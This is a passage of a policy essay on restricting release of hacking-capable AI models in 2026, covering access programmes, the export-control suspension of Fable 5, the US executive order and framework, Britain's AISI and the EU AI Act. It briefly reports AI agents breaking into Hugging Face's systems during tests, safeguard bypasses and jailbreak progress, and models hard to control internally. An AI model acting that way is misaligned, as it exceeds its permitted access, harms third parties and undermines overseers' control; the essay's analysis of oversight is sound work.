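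Vetted access could solve part of the problem, since even Anthropic's lowest tier now covers this kind of work. But the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so a company would need approval before an attack. A company that has never had a serious break-in may not think to apply.

A month earlier, US export controls had cut off everyone's access to Fable. More than 40 security specialists, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, asked for its return in a letter described in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, because other models, some of them Chinese, could do the same things. Turner, in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*, later counted more than 50 signatories. The signatories predicted this harm without measuring it, and Fable came back 19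 days after the ban.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who led the effort, accepts some restriction. He had earlier called Project Glasswing "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June, he told Axios that Fable could write a proof of concept, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete automated attack. Some of the best-known critics of restriction therefore accept a limit on exploit writing, but disagree with the companies about how much other security work that limit should block.

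### Who chooses the winners?

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. The launch partners included one bank, JPMorganChase, although the US Federal Reserve chair had warned the chief executives of all the largest banks about the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got access, while several competing security companies did not. A company that can examine its products with a better tool should be able to sell safer products, and a security firm can also advertise its early access. Nobody has yet shown that any competitor lost customers as a result. Outsiders can't easily check how fair the selection was, because Anthropic did not name most of the organisations it admitted beyond the launch partners.

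Anthropic also restricted work that could help its competitors. Fable came out in June with safeguards against using it to develop frontier AI, while Anthropic's researchers used both Fable and Mythos for that purpose. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets access to such models "a new form of power". It mentions several possible motives, including profit, national security, and building a lead that would make a later pause easier. It also quotes a social media user who observed that sincere safety measures "often look exactly like" attempts to entrench one's own power. Even if a private company has good intentions, then, that doesn't settle whether it should have this power.

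Selling the model to everyone would remove the advantage held by a few chosen customers, but the developer would still set the price and the rules. Only publishing the weights ends that control. A developer that wants to keep the weights private can at least publish its criteria for access. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests choosing defenders by how securely they can use a model and how much other people depend on them. Anthropic has published its conditions for applicants since it merged its programmes in October, which is fairer than choosing partners privately.

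### Checking claims about a model few people can use

In April, most scientists couldn't test Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview by repeating the work, as they normally would, because they didn't have access to the model. According to Claw Times, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Anthropic had not "substantiated" its claims. Researchers without access also can't study how the model fails or look for weaknesses in its safeguards.

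Independent testers can fill part of this gap. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview within days of the announcement, and CAISI, its American counterpart, has also published results. But this leaves the public dependent on a few organisations, whose results could easily stop being published. In June, Transformer noted reports that the US national cyber director had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, though CAISI did publish results for Kimi K3 the following month.

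Some research, such as Mosk's study, needs no access to the model because it relies on public records of flaws and attacks. Researchers can learn from these records whether companies disclosed more flaws, but not how the model found them or how often it was wrong. To study those questions, university researchers could work with the model under the developer's supervision, which would be much less risky than a public release. They would need the right to publish unfavourable results, because otherwise the developer could allow only favourable ones to be published.

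### Was the restriction marketing?

Schneier called the April announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic's chief executive of "hype and exaggeration", according to Claw Times. Researchers found that small open models could reproduce many of the flaw analyses Anthropic had published.

The official tests contradict the claim that the model's ability was mostly hype. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated company network. Mosk cites CAISI's results on ExploitBench:

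| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |

The other two models came out weeks later and still scored much lower. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model tested solved more than 15.

These results also show that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than some of the coverage suggested. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The danger was real, but OpenAI's release makes it reasonable to ask whether Anthropic could have done something similar sooner.

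Another theory is that Anthropic restricted access because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argued on launch day that the main constraint was hardware, not safety. A month later, *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that this suspicion was growing as Anthropic's services had reliability problems. Anthropic said the restriction was purely for safety.

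Scarce computing power may well have made the decision to restrict Mythos Preview easier. The model cost two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5 did in June, which is consistent with it being expensive to run. But a company short of capacity could have raised the price or put customers on a waiting list. It would have no reason to block one subject, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5 to everyone with its hacking abilities restricted. This is good evidence that safety mattered in June, though it can't prove what executives were thinking in April.

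Anyone who holds the marketing theory also has to explain why Anthropic later relaxed its safeguards. Customers had complained about refusals, and in September the company promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described this as a commercially friendly move shortly before Anthropic was due to go public. Announcing a dangerous model may attract attention, but restricting it reduces sales. A decision to restrict a model can still be right even if the company benefits from the publicity.

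### What a developer can't take back

The one large advantage of restriction is that a developer can end it at any time but can't take back published weights. If Anthropic keeps a model private for too long, it can still release it later.

Delay can also do permanent harm. A hospital that loses its patient records because nobody found a flaw in time won't recover them when the model comes out. The decision to delay should depend on whether waiting is likely to prevent more harm than it causes.

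Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that publishing a model's weights would cause $10 billion more damage than it prevents. If the model is safe to publish, each month of delay costs defenders $200 million. The developer could spend three months on further tests, which would reveal the danger, if it exists, with probability *q*. In billions of dollars, waiting then saves an expected

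0.10 × *q* × 10 = *q*

and costs

0.90 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.54

With these invented numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests have at least a 54% chance of revealing the danger. If someone else is about to publish an equally capable model, much of the damage will happen anyway, so waiting prevents less of it. But if defenders use the three months to patch their software, waiting can be worthwhile even when the tests reveal nothing.

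The argument is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it. Someone can therefore consistently support wide access to hosted models and oppose publishing the weights of the most dangerous ones.

The companies disagree about open weights, and most have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in July urging the US government not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading AI company to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A week earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to competing closed models.

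Clem Delangue also runs a business that depends on open models, Hugging Face. After the July break-in, he said that AI safety "won’t be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. The incident supports this, since Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. But companies can share information about incidents and safeguards without publishing the weights of every model.

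### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also keep a model to itself. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions that it never intends to sell.

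By November, employees were discussing whether this should become the rule for the strongest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

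Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and competitors from training their own models on its answers. But outside defenders can't use it either, and only the company gains whatever advantage it offers. If the public doesn't know what the model can do, other organisations can't prepare for when a competitor or a hostile government builds one like it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. For example, OpenAI had never meant to release the main model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. Mills also reports that some newer models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, so limiting them to employees wouldn't remove that danger.

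Some people want developers to keep their strongest models to themselves but sell products built on them, for uses such as science or mathematics. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a similar arrangement for security, in which a government or developer uses a restricted model to test other organisations' defences with their permission. A power company could learn how a hostile state might break into its network without using the model itself. The company would have to trust the model's operator with the results, and the operator would need to be sure that the model attacked only the systems it had permission to test.

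## What say do governments have before release?

A government can test a model before release, advise its developer, or block the release. If officials can only test and advise, the developer is free to ignore them. As of December 2026, the formal arrangements in the United States and Britain let officials only test and advise, and companies took part voluntarily. Even so, the US government had forced one of the year's most important models off the market in June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that said it did not create mandatory licensing. The European Union had stronger legal powers, but they were only four months old.

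### Testing by agreement

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

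Companies can also benefit from the testing. OpenAI says CAISI and Britain's AISI helped improve its security through joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse and through tests of whole products. But CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in testing, and the public may never learn the results. Senator Ted Budd raised this second problem in June in *CAISI Letter* (2026), after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

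### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", and other technology leaders.

The text of the order that Trump did sign is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process for new models:

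- The agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
- The developer and the government can together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

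Developers can decline everything on this list except the label. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, points out that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark used to assign it. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access can be commercially valuable.

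Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government's access therefore comes before even the restricted stage of a staged release. Under this rule, the NSA could have had Mythos Preview for a month before Microsoft or the Linux Foundation saw it. News reports disagree about the timing. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) puts the 30 days before "broader release", while Mitchell puts them simply before release.

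A review at that point delays defenders as well as attackers. Mythos Preview's head start in writing exploits lasted a little under five months. If the partners had first waited 30 days for officials, and competitors had still caught up on the same date, the partners would have lost about a fifth of that time. A review that ran while they were already using the model would not have delayed them.

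Other parts of the order could help defenders left out of the companies' own programmes. Trump told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate their searches for flaws and decide which patches come first. If the clearinghouse works, it would help maintainers who get overlapping reports from several companies.

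The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on new models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limits only what officials can do under that section. Other laws still applied, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after the US government, AISI and private testers had spent weeks helping it look for ways around the model's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a US export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched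 both models off for everyone. It apologises for the interruption in a notice on the models' launch page.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it later identified the report by Amazon's researchers as the source of that concern. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

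Anthropic had found that weaker models could do the same things, so the bypass was probably minor. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the ban and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's specialists didn't share the alarm, at least by the end of June.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm warns that letting a foreign colleague use a controlled model can count as an export even if that person is in an American office. A company might break the rule without noticing if, for example, an internal tool automatically sends employees' requests to the newest model.

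On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Fortune (2026), its letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials released it first because they could limit who used it. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is a much vaguer standard than whether a jailbreak gives attackers new abilities.

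Anthropic faced a ban three days after the launch despite government testing beforehand, but it still promised to cooperate more. It said it would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to help government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research.

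### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. The model came out on 26 June to about 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. OpenAI had not expected these restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan describe a process in which OpenAI sent officials names and received feedback. CAISI was also reviewing the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz (2026).

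OpenAI's own tests had put Sol below the Critical level. The model found the beginnings of exploits in Firefox and Chrome but did not complete a working one. The government was therefore more cautious than OpenAI's framework required.

OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but Tom's Hardware cites sources who say that Lutnick phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned against releasing the model without approval. With Anthropic's best models switched off, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, so what was formally advice worked much like a power to block the release. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

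Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that officials had turned existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also saw an informal licensing system without consistent rules or transparency. In June, though no longer in August, officials could answer that the promised framework wasn't due for another month and that they had to do something about models they considered dangerous.

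### A framework kept private

On 4 August, the White House presented its finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), but the government decided not to publish it. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

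Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the model. For up to 30 days, it stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it.

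The limit on employees is unusual because earlier proposals often did not address what companies do with unreleased models. But the limit takes effect only when a developer submits a model for review before release, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the finished product. This makes the tests more accurate, but a company will find it harder to make major changes a few weeks before a planned launch.

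The framework excludes open-weight models, although a review before release matters most for them because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. On the day the White House told companies about this exclusion, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the government wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion mainly affects American models, since Chinese developers would be unlikely to send theirs to the NSA. Nolan found disagreement over whether it helps the American models. They face fewer obstacles, but customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

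The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. By September, federal agencies had been sued amid allegations that the framework could be used to hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and hostile states could learn what American officials worry about. These risks don't explain why the public also can't read the definition of a covered model, the rules for reviewers or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

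### Did Astra and Fable 5.2 go through it?

Astra went through a voluntary government review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced in August that the model might be Critical, it planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate it before deployment. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that on 2 September, the day before the release, Altman called the administration's review a "productive process".

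OpenAI still described the evaluation as a future step on 7 August, so it probably took no more than 27 days. OpenAI did not mention the evaluation in its detailed account of Astra's safeguards on 1 September. The delay was OpenAI's decision, and it is unclear whether officials asked for any changes.

It is less clear whether Fable 5.2 went through the framework before its release in November. Anthropic's June promise of early access would cover the model if the company considered it a significant advance in areas such as hacking. The government hasn't helped clarify this. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but didn't say which companies were taking part.

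### Britain can test but not block

AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Companies have given it models before release, sometimes with the cyber safeguards off, and it also tests the safeguards. How much it can find depends on how long it has to test, and it had only a brief initial period before Fable 5's release. Anthropic released the model even though AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and disclosed that progress the same day.

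AISI has no legal power to delay a release, and some of its most important results arrive too late to affect one. It published Astra's success on the Zero Energy network three months after OpenAI put the model on sale. Such a result can still influence the next release and serve as a warning to companies that need to improve their defences.

AISI's influence comes largely from its expertise and public reports. A company that released a model against AISI's advice might have to explain itself to customers and journalists. But AISI needs the company's goodwill to get access to its next model, which could make AISI reluctant to criticise the company harshly. A legal right to test models would remove that pressure, even if ministers could not block a release.

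### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more authority. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

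These powers let the Commission investigate and intervene, but the act doesn't require a developer to get the Commission's approval before each release. A company can therefore release a model first and be investigated later, though the threat of losing the European market may make it more careful beforehand.

The first major use of these powers may concern accidents during testing. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to an October article in The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

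According to the same article, some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the law. Article 2 of the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could argue that it ran ExploitGym in an isolated laboratory, mostly with a model it never meant to sell. The Commission could answer that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's real servers. OpenAI's position seems stronger if the exemption depends on the kind of test a company intended rather than on what actually happened. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have the least authority over a model while it is being tested with its safeguards off.

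| Arrangement | Testing before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | If the company agrees | None |
| US executive order | For up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None |
| US export controls | Not required | Can cut off foreign nationals, which in June led Anthropic to cut off everyone |
| Britain's AISI | If the company agrees | None |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models, but companies don't need its prior approval | Can restrict access to the European market |

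### Should governments be able to say no?

Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases even in its June statement against the export controls. It wanted the process to be set out in law and to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

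The power over training differs most from the executive order. A regulator who could only block releases would have had no say over the research model OpenAI was testing in July. The regulator would need people inside the company to notice such a problem in time, which is one reason for the resident evaluators.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets the rules it wants, often ones that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already employs many of the specialists it would need to comply and would benefit if the rules slowed down developers of cheap open-weight models.

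But having to wait before using a much stronger model would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could also protect small developers by publishing a threshold so that the rules applied only to models with dangerous abilities. The existing framework is open to the same criticism. According to Nolan's source, officials went through it with only a handful of companies present, and smaller ones can't object to terms they haven't seen. Large companies would find it harder to shape a law in their favour if everyone could read the draft.

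Other proposals focus more on who does the reviewing. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal system. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security establishment. OpenAI has proposed expanding CAISI into the main federal body for evaluating frontier models and making companies report critical incidents. Its proposal would leave developers with more control than a licensing system would. The NSA is likely to know more about foreign hackers than a civilian agency, but it also breaks into foreign systems, so it might want to keep some of the flaws a new model finds secret.

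Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the government is already building something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. The Fable 5 ban supports this concern, because the order Anthropic received took effect at once and came without specific reasons or a published standard the company could try to meet. A better law could require written reasons, a quick appeal to technically qualified judges, and a deadline after which the release goes ahead unless officials have objected.

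Even with these protections, officials would probably block too many releases. The public would blame them for a disastrous attack that followed a release they had allowed, but hardly anyone would notice a hospital that was hacked because a useful model came out late. Officials would also struggle, as developers do, to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

A national government's power to block releases also has limited reach. Even if the US government had kept Fable 5 off the market for a year, it could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.
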